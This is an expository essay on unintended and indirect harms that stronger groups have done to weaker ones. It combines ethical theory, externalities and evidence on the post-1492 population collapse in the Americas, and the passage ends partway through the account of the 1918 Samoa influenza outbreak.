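# Unintended and indirect harms from technologically stronger to weaker groups

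## What counts as an unintended and indirect harm

Groups with weaker technology have often suffered badly from contact with groups whose technology was stronger. Armies and massacres caused some of that suffering, but much of it came from infection, pollution, the collapse of livelihoods, and weapons that spread into local wars. In November 1918, for example, the steamer Talune brought influenza from Auckland to Apia, the main port of New Zealand-occupied Western Samoa. The port's health officer let sick passengers go ashore. NZHistory's *Influenza in Samoa* gives a later estimate that about 8,500 people died, 22 percent of the population. The Samoan Epidemic Commission (1919), set up by New Zealand, found several officials at fault but did not suggest that anyone had wanted the deaths.

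The claim under test is that much of the harm stronger groups have done to weaker ones was, as in this case, indirect and unintended. "Stronger" and "weaker" refer to power, meaning technology and organisation, not to worth. If the claim is true, good intentions do little to protect weaker groups, because a powerful group can ruin a weaker one without any hostile purpose. If it is false, calling these harms side effects mostly excuses people who knew what they were doing. The question is relevant again because widely used AI systems now affect many people who had no part in building them.

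### Route and state of mind

"Indirect" and "unintended" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A harm is indirect when it reaches the victim through some process in between, such as an infection, a market, an ecosystem or a third group, rather than straight from the act, as with a bullet. A harm is unintended when it was neither the aim of the act nor a means to that aim, whether or not the actor foresaw it.

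Both direct and indirect harm can be intended or unintended. A driver who reverses over a cyclist without seeing them does direct harm by accident. An army that surrounds a town to starve it into surrender does indirect harm, through the food supply, and intends it. The harm is intended even if the general sincerely hopes for a quick surrender with no deaths, because his plan relies on hunger.

Philosophers have debated the distinction between intended and unintended harm for centuries under the name of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. In the standard example, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another hits a military target knowing that civilians nearby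 will die. Both may kill the same number of civilians with the same certainty, but only the first needs the deaths to achieve his aim.

As a rough test, a harm is intended if the plan would have failed without it. The siege would fail if the town had plenty of food, while the Talune's voyage would have gone better without the influenza. The test does not settle every case, because an actor can describe a plan very narrowly. A miner who dynamites a blocked tunnel with a man stuck in it could insist that the plan needed only an open tunnel, not a death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have no agreed solution to it.

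The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, proposed a different distinction, based on whether the plan involves the victims. This matters wherever a stronger party puts people to work. Suppose a mine owner forces labourers to dig in bad air, and dust from the mine also sickens a village nearby. Nobody's death benefits the owner, but the owner does gain by having the labourers underground, whereas the villagers play no part in the plan. For Quinn, harm to people whom the plan uses in this way needs a stronger justification, even if nobody intends the harm.

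### Four levels of knowledge

Unintended harms range from calculated sacrifices to pure bad luck, so it is useful to sort them by what the actor knew. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, and these terms fit a fourfold scale fairly well. In every row below, someone burns garden rubbish, and the smoke drifts next door and makes a neighbour ill.

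| Level of knowledge | The person with the bonfire | Nearest legal term |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Lights the fire to drive the neighbour out | Purposely: the harm is the actor's "conscious object" |
| Foreseen and accepted | Wants only to get rid of the leaves, notices the wind and the open windows, and lights the fire anyway | Knowingly, if harm is practically certain; recklessly, if the actor consciously disregards a serious and unjustifiable risk |
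| Foreseeable but ignored | Never checks the wind, though anyone in the garden could feel it | Negligently: the actor should have been aware of the risk |
| Not foreseeable at the time | Burns a shrub whose smoke nobody yet knows to be poisonous | None |

The hardest distinction to draw from old records is between foreseeable and unforeseeable harm. The Code judges negligence by what a reasonable person would have noticed in the actor's situation, which rules out hindsight. Earlier disasters and written warnings are therefore the best evidence of what people could have foreseen. The Samoan Epidemic Commission thought it "common knowledge" that measles had killed enormous numbers of people in the Pacific islands some years before. Officials could thus have foreseen the danger of an imported infection, even if they knew little about this particular influenza.

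The level can also change as a practice continues. Someone who burns the shrub again after the neighbour has fallen ill and a doctor has explained why can no longer plead ignorance. People within a "stronger party" may also know different things. Apia's health officer testified that he would not have passed the ship had he known that influenza was now a notifiable disease in New Zealand. Officials in New Zealand knew but sent no message. Asking which people knew, and whether they could act, is usually more accurate than asking what an empire or an industry knew.

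Harm that is foreseen and accepted is the hardest to classify, because most people don't call it unintended. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable plan. In one version, the chairman is told the plan will also harm the environment and says he does not care, and 82 percent of readers said he harmed it intentionally. In the other, the plan will help the environment and he again says he does not care, but 77 percent said he did not help it intentionally. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even wider gap, with 90.5 percent saying the harm was intentional and 92.5 percent saying the help was not.

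The chairman's state of mind looks the same in both stories. People may infer intention partly from how bad the result is, which would be a serious hazard for anyone judging a historical catastrophe, or they may infer something more about the chairman's attitudes. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right. Either way, someone who calls a foreseen disaster "unintended" may be correct by the philosophers' definition and still sound evasive to nine listeners in ten. Historians dispute whether calling a harm "unintended" excuses colonisers at all.

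Defenders of the doctrine of double effect excuse a foreseen harm only if it was unintended and the good at stake is large enough to outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a common misreading the idea that lack of intent is enough. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the actor to try to keep the harm small. Michael Walzer, writing on war, argued that the actor must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. When someone foresaw a harm, it is therefore useful to ask what they gave up to reduce it.

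### Why people fail to foresee

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why actions have results that nobody expected, and identified five sources of such results.

Ignorance is the plainest cause. People act on incomplete knowledge, partly because finding out more takes time and effort. Error covers faulty reasoning, often the habit of assuming that a procedure that worked before will work in new circumstances. Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" means wanting the immediate result so much that one doesn't consider later results. Basic values can have a similar effect, when people do what faith or duty requires without asking what will follow. Merton's example came from Max Weber, who argued that Protestant discipline led to hard work and thrift, and so to wealth, which then wore the discipline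 away. Finally, making a prediction public can change what people do and so keep it from coming true. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and socialist agitation helped spread the labour organisations that slowed any such decline.

Some of these sources excuse more than others. Ignorance excuses when the missing knowledge was out of reach, but much less when asking the right person would have supplied it. Immediate interest hardly excuses at all. The Samoan Epidemic Commission remarked that the Talune's officers did not welcome quarantine delays and that the passengers wanted to get off as soon as possible. These ordinary motives contributed to thousands of deaths. Self-defeating predictions also create a problem for historians, because when people heed a warning and no disaster follows, the episode is easy to forget. The warnings people remember are therefore disproportionately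 the ones that were ignored.

In 1936 Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, a narrower term than "unintended". A doctor who prescribes a drug anticipates its side effects without intending them. Merton later used the two words interchangeably. Much of social science did the same, and tended to overlook harms that somebody had foreseen and accepted. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on the politics of technology design, argues that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns.

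### Costs that fall on other people

Merton's list mostly concerns harm that people failed to foresee. Economists use the idea of an externality to explain why people also cause harm that they can see. An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people who take no part in the decision and are not paid for bearing it. (Benefits can spill over in the same way.) Pollution is the usual example. Helbling's *Externalities*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, explains that a polluter counts its own costs and profits but not the medical bills of the people near the smokestack, so it produces more than it would if it had to bear the whole cost.

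A textbook chapter with the same title, *Externalities*, works through the case of two firms on one river. The upstream firm employs $L_u$ workers at wage $w$ and sells its output $F_u(L_u)$ at a price of 1. To maximise profit it hires until the last worker adds exactly what they cost:

$$F_u'(L_u) = w$$

Its waste kills fish, so the output of the downstream firm, $F_d(L_d, L_u)$, falls as $L_u$ rises. Anyone who wanted the largest total profit for the two firms together would stop hiring upstream at a different point:

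$$F_u'(L_u) + \frac{\partial F_d}{\partial L_u} = w$$

The added term is negative, so the upstream firm employs too many people and pollutes too much. At the employment level the firm chooses, its last worker brings in barely more than they cost, so a small cut in employment would cost the firm almost nothing and would immediately benefit the fishery. The firm still has no reason to make the cut, because the gain goes to somebody else. This result doesn't depend on the firm being malicious or unaware of the harm.

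Economists have two standard remedies for such harms, and both are least likely to work where the gap in power is widest. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of harm they do. In 1960 Ronald Coase pointed out that the parties could also bargain: the fishery could pay the upstream firm to pollute less, or the firm could pay for the right to pollute, depending on who owns the river. Helbling writes that such a bargain requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and no uncertainty or great difference in what each side knows. Often none of these conditions holds for a weaker party. Its claim to the land or water may have no standing in the stronger party's courts, and it may not know what is in the river. Pigou's tax requires a government that counts the victims' losses.

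Harm caused by price changes is a special case, because the textbook's strict definition of an externality excludes it. Under that definition, a fishery bears an externality if a refinery's waste harms it, but not if expensive fuel does. A price change transfers money from some people to others. When one more student becomes an economist, the pay of other economists falls a little, and their employers save the same amount. This argument is sound for the total, but the person whose income fell is still worse off. It also assumes that markets work well, and Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that with poor information and incomplete markets, price effects can cause real inefficiency. A household that can no longer afford something because richer buyers have bid up the price has suffered an indirect harm, even if the strict definition excludes it.

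### The four-link chain

Any harm of this kind breaks down into four links, and each one is a question that evidence can answer:

1. What did the stronger party release or demand?
2. How did it travel?
3. Why was the weaker party vulnerable?
4. Who could have stopped it?

The first link includes "demand" because buyers can do damage from a great distance without sending anything. A high price for a fur or a mineral is enough to get other people to hunt or mine it. The third link, vulnerability, can itself result from the first. Hungry or crowded people die of diseases they might otherwise survive, and sometimes the stronger party made them hungry or crowded. In that case, their vulnerability is part of the harm rather than an explanation of it.

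The last link includes people who failed to act. The *Model Penal Code* generally punishes an omission only if the law imposed a duty to act and the person was physically able to do so. Rulers take on such duties when they take over a territory. The Samoan Epidemic Commission applied much the same reasoning when it found that New Zealand's health or defence department had failed in its duty by not warning Samoa by wireless, since New Zealand was then responsible for the islanders' welfare. The commission also estimated that the precaution at the port, a medical check of everyone on board, would take only an hour for a ship of the Talune's size.

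Weakness matters most at the last two links. The same virus can arrive on the same ship in a rich port and a poor one, but a group with little food, money or land to spare, and few healthy people to nurse the sick, is less able to hold out until the worst is over. It also tends to hear of the danger late. The public in Apia learned how serious the pandemic was from letters and newspapers that arrived on the Talune with the virus. A weaker group also has no say in how the danger is handled. Samoans under military occupation could neither close the port nor replace the officer who opened it. The gap in information also affects blame, because a stronger party that knows more about a danger than the people exposed to it has less excuse for failing to foresee the harm.

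## Epidemics and conquest in the Americas after 1492

The fall in the Indigenous population of the Americas after Columbus landed in 1492 is the largest case of this kind, and the one people most often describe as an accident. According to the familiar account, much of which is right, Europeans unknowingly brought smallpox, measles and influenza to people who had no defence against them, and most of those people died. But Europeans also conquered, enslaved and resettled many of the people who fell ill, and historians have argued for decades about how many would have died without the conquest.

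### How many people lived there in 1492

Nobody took a census of the hemisphere before the epidemics, so researchers work backwards from later evidence. Spanish officials recorded army sizes, baptisms and the tribute each town paid. To estimate population from tribute, a historian has to assume how much each household paid, how many people lived in it and how many people paid nothing. Archaeologists count houses and guess how many were occupied at the same time, or apply the population density of a well-studied district to similar land elsewhere. Some historians multiply an early colonial count by an assumed rate of loss, so their results can't be used as evidence of how large the loss was.

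In the 1930s, A. L. Kroeber estimated that 8.4 million people lived in the Americas before European contact. Henry Dobyns later proposed 112 million (David Jones, *Virgin Soils Revisited*, 2003). The estimated decline depends heavily on the starting figure. If about six million Indigenous people were alive in 1600, the population had fallen by 29 percent from Kroeber's estimate or by about 95 percent from Dobyns's.

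Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, tried to combine all the published figures for the population of the Americas before 1492. They collected 119 estimates for seven regions and deliberately did not rate them for quality. They then added up every possible combination, about $2 \times 10^{28}$ sums. The median total was 60.5 million, and half of the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. A second method, which drew combinations at random, gave 64.1 million.

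For 1600 they had only seven regional figures, so they used the median of the published totals for the hemisphere, which was six million. Subtracting that from 60.5 million gives a loss of 54.5 million people, or 90 percent, with a range of 87 to 92 percent. This range looks more precise than it is because it holds the 1600 figure at six million and varies only the 1492 figure. It also measures how far scholars disagree, which is not quite the same as how wrong they might be, since many of their estimates rest on the same few documents. Most modern figures for Hispaniola, for instance, go back to a report by one friar, Bartolomé de las Casas.

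Koch and colleagues also looked for physical traces of the population decline. Farmers in the Americas cleared land with fire, so fewer farmers should have left less charcoal in lake beds. Twelve of 24 charcoal records show less burning in the 1500s, and the team attributes six of those declines to population loss. It also estimates that wild plants grew back on 56 million hectares of farmland. The carbon this regrowth took up, together with related effects, would account for 47 to 67 percent of a dip in atmospheric carbon dioxide recorded in Antarctic ice. Some climate researchers think wetter weather explains the drop in burning, so the charcoal supports a large population decline but does not establish its size.

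A 90 percent loss doesn't by itself reveal what killed people, or even how fast. Jones points out that a steady decline of 2 to 3 percent a year is enough, because small losses compound:

$$(1 - 0.023)^{100} \approx 0.10$$

A population in which deaths slightly outnumber births every year can lose nine-tenths of its members in a century without a single great epidemic. Some populations did collapse suddenly. John Smith found the New England coast well populated in 1614, but five years later another English captain found old fields there with no people on them. Elsewhere the decline was slower or much smaller, according to figures compiled by the geographer Linda Newson and cited by Jones.

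| Region | People before contact for each person left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Peruvian coast | 58 | 98% |
| Mexico, worst-hit areas | 47.8 | 98% |
| Nicaragua | 40 | 97.5% |
| Honduras | 24 | 96% |
| Mexico, least-hit areas | 6.6 | 85% |
| Chiapas | 5.1 | 80% |
| Peruvian highlands | 3.4 | 71% |

The Peruvian region of Huamanga lost only 20 percent of its people between 1532 and 1570, and the Navajo population grew steadily after Europeans arrived. Any explanation has to account for both the very high losses in most places and the differences between places.

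### Crosby's thesis and Diamond's version

The American historian Alfred Crosby gave the disease account its modern form in a 1976 article on "virgin soil epidemics". He used the term for epidemics among people who have had no previous contact with a disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". Because nobody in such a population has immunity from an earlier infection, almost everyone can catch the disease at once.

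Many later writers remembered that phrase and little else. According to Jones, Crosby played down the idea of genetic weakness and ended the article by reporting that scientists leaned towards environmental explanations. The causes Crosby listed included lack of exposure in childhood, malnutrition, the social chaos of colonisation, and Indigenous habits such as treating fevers with sweat baths. Crosby couldn't say how much each cause contributed, so people have since cited the article both for and against inborn weakness. Crosby added to the confusion in a later book by describing an Old World "superman" whose ancestors had adapted to thousands of years of disease.

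Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) made a simpler version famous. Diamond argued that because Eurasia stretches from east to west, crops and farm animals could spread a long way without leaving the climate that suited them. More food supported denser settlements, where people lived close to livestock and caught new diseases from them. Over many generations, he argued, the survivors evolved substantial resistance. When their descendants met people who had never been exposed to these diseases, epidemics killed up to 99 percent of the unexposed population.

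Diamond meant this as an alternative to racial theories of history, because it traces the process back to the shape of the continents. Jones objects that the argument still requires one side to have had better genes for surviving infection by 1532, when the conquistador Francisco Pizarro met the Inca emperor Atahuallpa. This describes Diamond's claim fairly but doesn't refute it, because whether the genetic difference existed is a question of evidence, however uncomfortable the idea may be.

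### What "no immunity" could mean

Everyone except people with rare inherited disorders can mount a defence against viruses and bacteria, so the claim that Indigenous Americans had no immunity is literally false. Jones distinguishes three more plausible things that writers might mean. Indigenous people may have lacked genes that protected Europeans, they may have lacked the antibodies that Europeans acquired as children, or hunger, exhaustion and stress may have weakened their immune systems. The distinction matters because conquerors can be responsible for people's hunger but not for their genes.

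Several findings make the genetic explanation plausible. Carrying one copy of the sickle cell gene protects people against malaria. In India, children with type A blood were seven times as likely as other children to catch smallpox and twice as likely to die of it. Researchers have also found an unusually weak response to tuberculosis among the Yanomami of the Amazon, and a gene variant in one Indigenous family in Canada that raised the risk of the disease tenfold.

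Most of this is weak evidence about 1492. Nearly all Indigenous Americans have type O blood, so the finding about type A, if it applies to them at all, suggests they should have been safer from smallpox. The Yanomami carry many parasites, which could explain their response to tuberculosis. The immunologist Francis Black found that they and other isolated Amazonian groups responded normally to measles and to vaccines against several diseases. Jones also doubts that Europeans had enough time to evolve an advantage, since smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, a little over a thousand years before 1492.

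Genetic research since 2003 has produced mixed evidence on whether epidemics changed European genes. *Ancient DNA insights into pathogens and their hosts* (Blevins, Ávila-Arcos and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a gene variant that makes tuberculosis more likely became much rarer in Europe after the Bronze Age, so disease does seem to have changed European genes in that case. The evidence for the Black Death is much weaker. One team reported in 2022 that the plague had favoured certain immune genes, but a 2025 reanalysis corrected for gaps in the old DNA and found no such change in the main gene. If a plague that killed a third or more of Europe's people left no clear genetic trace, it's risky to assume that smallpox did.

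*A time transect of exomes from a Native American population* compared the protein-coding DNA of 50 people who lived on the Northwest Coast of North America before or after European contact. Variants of one immune gene, HLA-DQA1, were very common in the earlier group and much rarer in the later one. The effective population size, roughly the number of people who would account for the genetic variety if everyone had an equal chance of leaving descendants, fell by 57 percent. *Genetic insights into the peoples who shaped the American continent* (2026) interprets the change in HLA-DQA1 as a case of variants that helped against local diseases but did harm once European ones arrived. That may be right, but *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population* says only that selection "may" have acted, and a shift in one gene can't show how many people died because of it.

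Black suggested a different genetic problem, that Indigenous Americans were too similar to one another. A measles virus adapts to the immune system of the person it infects, so it is more dangerous to the next person if that person's immune system is similar. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, takes the idea seriously and reports that Indigenous Americans have only 1/64 of the diversity of Europeans or Africans in the relevant antigens. Jones considers Black's idea plausible but still speculative for the historical epidemics, and Koch and colleagues find no evidence that genetic differences made the epidemics worse.

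The case for childhood immunity is much stronger. In sixteenth-century Spain, smallpox was a common and fairly mild childhood disease. One Spanish doctor found it remarkable that a man he knew had reached twenty without catching it. Survivors were immune for life, so when smallpox returned, the children fell ill while the adults nursed them and brought in the harvest. In Mexico in 1520, it struck people of all ages. McCaa reasons that if children made up a third of the population, Mexico's death rate would have been three times the European rate even before counting deaths from lack of care.

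This explanation doesn't need any difference between peoples, because Europeans without earlier exposure died in large numbers too. Iceland had too few inhabitants for smallpox to circulate permanently. When a ship brought it back in 1707, it killed 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people within a year, according to Jones. (Koch and colleagues give a lower figure, 20 to 25 percent of the population.)

Childhood infection gives lasting immunity to only some diseases. Influenza changes enough to infect the same person again, and most bacterial infections leave little lasting protection. Jones suspects that ordinary pneumonia and diarrhoea killed a great many people whom the chroniclers hardly noticed. Some European diseases were also not new to the Americas. Tuberculosis existed in South America before 1492, in a form that people on the Peruvian coast apparently caught from seals. Blevins and colleagues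 suggest that European strains later replaced this form partly because the people who already had it were among the first to die amid new infections and forced social change.

Hunger weakens immunity. Lack of protein impairs the body's defences, and lack of vitamin A makes measles deadlier. Infection then raises the need for food while reducing appetite. Harsh conditions could also cause very high death rates among people of European descent. Nearly 40 percent of Union soldiers with smallpox died in the American Civil War, as did 40 percent of soldiers with measles during the siege of Paris in 1870 and 1871. At Jamestown, the first lasting English colony in Virginia, 80 percent of the colonists died between 1607 and 1625.

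Skeletons show that malnutrition was already widespread before contact, and life expectancy in the cities of Mexico and Central America was only 21 to 26 years, about the same as in medieval European cities. Jones attributes the regional differences mostly to social conditions, but climate probably explains part of them. He has some good comparisons, such as the Maya of Lamanai, who lived under heavy Spanish control and died at a higher rate than the more isolated Maya of Tipu. However, the widest gaps in Newson's figures are between hot lowlands and cool highlands, and malaria and yellow fever, both from the Old World, thrive in the lowlands.

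### How conquest raised the death rate

When severe smallpox leaves no one in a house able to fetch water or food, people who might have survived the virus die of thirst or hunger. McCaa cites an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899 in which 6 percent of the patients who accepted nursing died, compared with 74 percent in a settlement that refused it. People chose whether to accept care, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of this large gap.

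Traders and missionaries started epidemics in many villages that no army had reached. Colonial disruption, through war, forced labour, removal, hunger and crowding, made the epidemics worse and kept them going. A village that missed the maize planting or the autumn hunt because of one epidemic was hungry when the next one came. If colonists had also taken its workers or stored food, it had even less to live on. The Pueblo peoples of the Southwest had to give the Spanish both food and labour during droughts. In Mexico, Spanish sheep ruined farmland. Officials in much of Spanish America moved scattered families into compact towns, where they were easier to tax and convert and where infections spread more quickly between houses.

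The slave trade also carried disease. Historians have traced smallpox from drought-stricken parts of West Africa to Brazil on slave ships. Skeletons from colonial Mexico contain hepatitis B and parvovirus strains that probably came from Africa, and Blevins and colleagues think that filthy conditions on the ships helped such infections spread. The captains chose to pack the ships, though they didn't want to carry viruses and lost money when captives fell sick.

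Conquest also reduced births, which chroniclers were less likely to record than deaths. Hungry and overworked women have fewer children, and couples separated by work in distant mines have fewer still. A population can recover from one bad epidemic within a few generations if its birth rate holds steady, but if births also fall, each epidemic strikes a smaller population than the last.

### Hispaniola before smallpox

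The population collapse on Hispaniola, the island that is now Haiti and the Dominican Republic, is the hardest to attribute almost entirely to imported disease. Spanish sources first record smallpox there in December 1518, twenty-six years after Columbus arrived. By then the island had already lost most of its Indigenous people, the Taíno.

Estimates of Hispaniola's population in 1492 run from 60,000 to 8 million, so the size of the decline that followed is uncertain too. Daniel Fernandes and colleagues, who studied ancient DNA from the Caribbean in 2021, inferred only a few tens of thousands for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together. That is hard to reconcile even with the first Spanish count of Hispaniola, in 1508, which Koch and colleagues give as 60,000. The argument about smallpox doesn't depend on the figure for 1492, however. In 1514, officials sharing out Indigenous workers among the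 settlers listed about 26,000 people. If the two counts covered roughly the same population, it fell by more than half in six years, without any recorded smallpox.

The Spanish were using the Taíno to mine gold. McCaa notes that within a decade of first contact they were raiding nearby islands for slaves to replace the workers who died. The Italian demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci argues that mining, taking people from their fields and breaking up families explain most of the early decline. The lists of 1514 contain strikingly few children, which fits this explanation.

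Historians who emphasise disease reply that other infections may have arrived earlier, which is quite possible. Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak on the island to 1497, and many of the settlers who came with Columbus's second voyage also fell ill. But nobody has firmly identified the disease, and it would have had to keep killing Taíno for two decades to explain the decline. The counts of 1508 and 1514 make it very difficult to treat forced labour as a minor cause.

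In 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told the settlers in a sermon that they were working people to death for gold. The Crown responded in 1512 with the Laws of Burgos, which regulated the forced labour but allowed it to continue. The settlers did not aim to kill people, since they wanted live workers, but from 1511 at the latest they foresaw the deaths and accepted them.

### Central Mexico, 1520 to 1576

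Smallpox arrived in Mexico during the Spanish conquest, carried by people in an expedition from Cuba under Pánfilo de Narváez that landed near Veracruz in April 1520. The disease moved inland over the summer. On 30 June the Mexica, the people of the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, drove out Hernán Cortés and nearly destroyed his force. Smallpox reached the city in September or October and lasted about sixty days. It killed many experienced soldiers and the new ruler, Cuitlahuac, who had reigned for only eighty days. Cortés returned to the Valley of Mexico around the new year and took the city in August 1521.

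Mexica elders later described the epidemic to the friar Bernardino de Sahagún. They recalled that the sick lay unable to turn over and that many starved because no one was looking after anyone else. Another friar, Toribio de Motolinía, wrote that everyone fell ill at the same time and nobody was left to make bread.

The historian Francis Brooks has argued that all this was exaggerated and that the outbreak was as mild as smallpox in Europe at the time. McCaa disagrees, having checked a much wider range of texts in Spanish and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. Brooks had relied on a history under Motolinía's name that is a careless abridgement by someone else. It says that more than half the people died in most provinces, whereas Motolinía's own text says that half died in some. McCaa also found that local annals, which usually noted an epidemic only if it was long and severe, often record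 smallpox as the main event of 1520. He concludes that between a tenth and a half of the population died, perhaps near the middle of that range. Koch and colleagues cite him for 30 to 50 percent, which is more definite than his discussion supports.

The Spanish had no theory of germs, but they knew that smallpox passed from person to person. They said it "stuck" to people, and a Spanish medical manual from before 1431 warned the healthy to keep away from the sick. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who sailed with Narváez, reported in August 1520 that Indigenous people from Cuba had brought the disease to the island of Cozumel, where he found very few inhabitants left. At least some members of the expedition could therefore have foreseen an outbreak on the mainland, though probably not its scale. Some Spaniards later welcomed the deaths. The conquistador Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who thought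 more than a quarter of the people had died, credited God with removing so many enemy warriors.

Warnings could help even in the 1500s. Motolinía wrote that when measles arrived in 1531, people had enough notice to tell the sick not to bathe, and fewer died than in 1520.

The two epidemics that followed, which began in 1545 and 1576, may have been worse. People called them *cocoliztli*, a Nahuatl word for pestilence. Together they killed an estimated 5 to 10 million people, and Scientific American's *Collapse of Aztec Society Linked to Catastrophic Salmonella Outbreak* reports that the first may have killed up to 80 percent of Mexico's Indigenous inhabitants. Sahagún said he buried 10,000 people in one town during the first epidemic. During the second, he described people dying of hunger because charity had run out and there was no one to bring them a jar of water.

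Nobody knows what disease cocoliztli was. *Salmonella enterica genomes from victims of a major sixteenth-century epidemic in Mexico* (Vågene, Herbig and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for bacterial DNA in skeletons from an epidemic cemetery at Teposcolula-Yucundaa, in the southern state of Oaxaca. The team used a program that compares all the DNA fragments in a sample with a large library of known microbes, so they didn't have to guess the disease in advance. They found *Salmonella enterica*, of a type that causes a fever similar to typhoid.

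The *Salmonella* finding shows that some of the dead had a serious infection, but not that it caused the whole epidemic. Many viruses carry their genes in RNA, which doesn't survive in old bones, so the search would have missed them. Blevins and colleagues add that researchers have since found the same bacterium in colonial burials unconnected with an epidemic. Witnesses described heavy bleeding and death within three or four days, which sounds more like a haemorrhagic virus. Intagliata reported at the time that the original team didn't blame *Salmonella* alone.

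The origin of cocoliztli is uncertain too. The same type of *Salmonella* existed in Norway about three centuries before Columbus, and *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* describes a related case in Spain, though a century too late to prove that Spaniards took it to Mexico. Rodolfo Acuña-Soto and colleagues have proposed that the disease was caused by a native virus, which rodents spread during severe droughts. If they are right, one of the deadliest diseases of the century was not imported, and the idea of a virgin-soil epidemic would not apply to it. Indigenous people still died at the highest rate, followed by Africans and then Europeans, according to *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*. That order matches how badly colonial society treated each group, but differences in earlier exposure to a similar disease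 could also explain it.

By then officials had heard much about causes other than disease. In 1565 Francisco Ceynos, a royal judge in Mexico City for more than thirty years, wrote that excessive taxes and mistreatment had reduced the population as much as smallpox and other illnesses had.

### Disease first or colonialism first

*Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, accepts that epidemics killed huge numbers of people in North America but argues against treating disease as an independent cause that took effect before colonisation really began. It argues that war, slave raiding, removal and hunger killed people directly, spread infections and prevented recovery. Kelton had earlier argued that smallpox became a regional disaster in the American Southeast only in the 1690s, when English traders were buying captives across the whole area,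 which connected communities that had previously had little contact.

In some places, the timing of the population loss supports this view. Koch and colleagues report that the Jemez province of New Mexico lost 87 percent of its people within a century of first contact in 1541. Matthew Liebmann and colleagues, who did the archaeological work, dated the collapse to after Spanish missionaries settled there in the 1620s, so contact alone apparently did not empty the province in the first eighty years or so.

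Disease explains the losses better in other places. The New England coast lost most of its people between 1614 and 1619, before the English had founded a lasting colony there. Smallpox, or something like it, reached the Inca empire in the 1520s, ahead of Pizarro. Tlaxcala, which fought on Cortés's side and kept unusual privileges, still suffered a catastrophic population decline. The historian Noble David Cook concluded from such cases that the type of colonial rule made no difference, which goes too far given how much losses varied. But colonial rule could hardly have caused deaths in places it hadn't yet reached.

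Koch and colleagues, writing after *Beyond Germs*, still treat epidemics as the main cause of most of the deaths. Part of their reasoning is arithmetic. They count at least eight major diseases and suppose that each killed 30 percent of the people who remained:

$$(1 - 0.3)^8 \approx 0.06$$

That would leave about 6 percent of the original population. The calculation shows that disease alone could have caused such a decline, but not that it did, because it assumes that every disease reached everybody and that the population never grew between epidemics. The geographer Thomas Whitmore addressed the second assumption by including births in a simulation of the Valley of Mexico's population. In his model, epidemics with plausible death rates still reduced the population faster than it could recover, even without war or social disruption. However, he took those death rates from historical epidemics,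 and many of their victims were presumably also hungry or without care.

### Why nobody can divide up the deaths

Disease and conquest made each other deadlier, so the deaths can't be split into two percentages that add up to 100. Better records would only make the estimates for each cause more precise. Suppose that smallpox infects all 1,000 people in a village. If they have food and nursing, 200 die. If colonists have taken their grain and their healthy workers, 400 die. Smallpox is responsible for all 400 deaths, because none would have happened without it, and colonisation is also responsible for half of them, because 200 of those people would have lived if the colonists hadn't come.

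Some narrower conclusions are fairly safe. The population fell catastrophically in most regions historians have studied, although the number of deaths is uncertain by tens of millions. In central Mexico, killing in battle was a secondary cause. McCaa finds wide agreement that disease started the decline there, and that harsh treatment and ecological damage deepened it. On Hispaniola, much of the decline came before any recorded smallpox. The first outbreaks of smallpox and measles were much worse because people had not been exposed in childhood, but evidence for an inherited weakness is still thin.

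The high losses almost everywhere are harder to explain. Even the Peruvian highlands, at the low end of Newson's range, lost about seven people in ten. Jones considers it defensible to attribute this either to a shared genetic vulnerability or to the combination of earlier malnutrition and colonial upheaval. He doubts anyone will ever settle the question, because European and American populations had mixed for about five hundred years before scientists could study their immune systems.

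## How quarantine and medical care changed death rates in Samoa and Amazonia

Twentieth-century outbreaks in Samoa and the Amazon are easier to study than the epidemics of the sixteenth-century Americas, which were poorly recorded and whose effects are hard to separate from those of conquest. In the later outbreaks, officials and anthropologists counted the dead, and neighbouring groups with similar ancestry sometimes had very different protection.

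Samoa in 1918 comes close to a natural experiment, in which similar groups happen to face different conditions without researchers assigning them. In 1899 the colonial powers agreed to split the archipelago between Germany and the United States, without consulting the Samoans. New Zealand occupied the larger German part in 1914. Samoans on both sides of the border shared a religion and a culture, married one another and sailed back and forth. In 1918 the American administration kept influenza out, but the New Zealand administration let it in.

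### The Talune's voyage

Influenza was already epidemic in Auckland when the Talune left on 30 October 1918. Two crew members who were ill with it were put ashore and replaced. The ship still sailed with a clean bill of health, because New Zealand did not make influenza a notifiable disease until 6 November.

Health authorities at Suva, in Fiji, examined everyone on board and quarantined the ship at the wharf, but the quarantine was loose. Local passengers went ashore, and the cargo was unloaded by Fijian labourers, many of whom then sailed with the ship to work at the other ports. Officials at Levuka, the next stop, quarantined it again.

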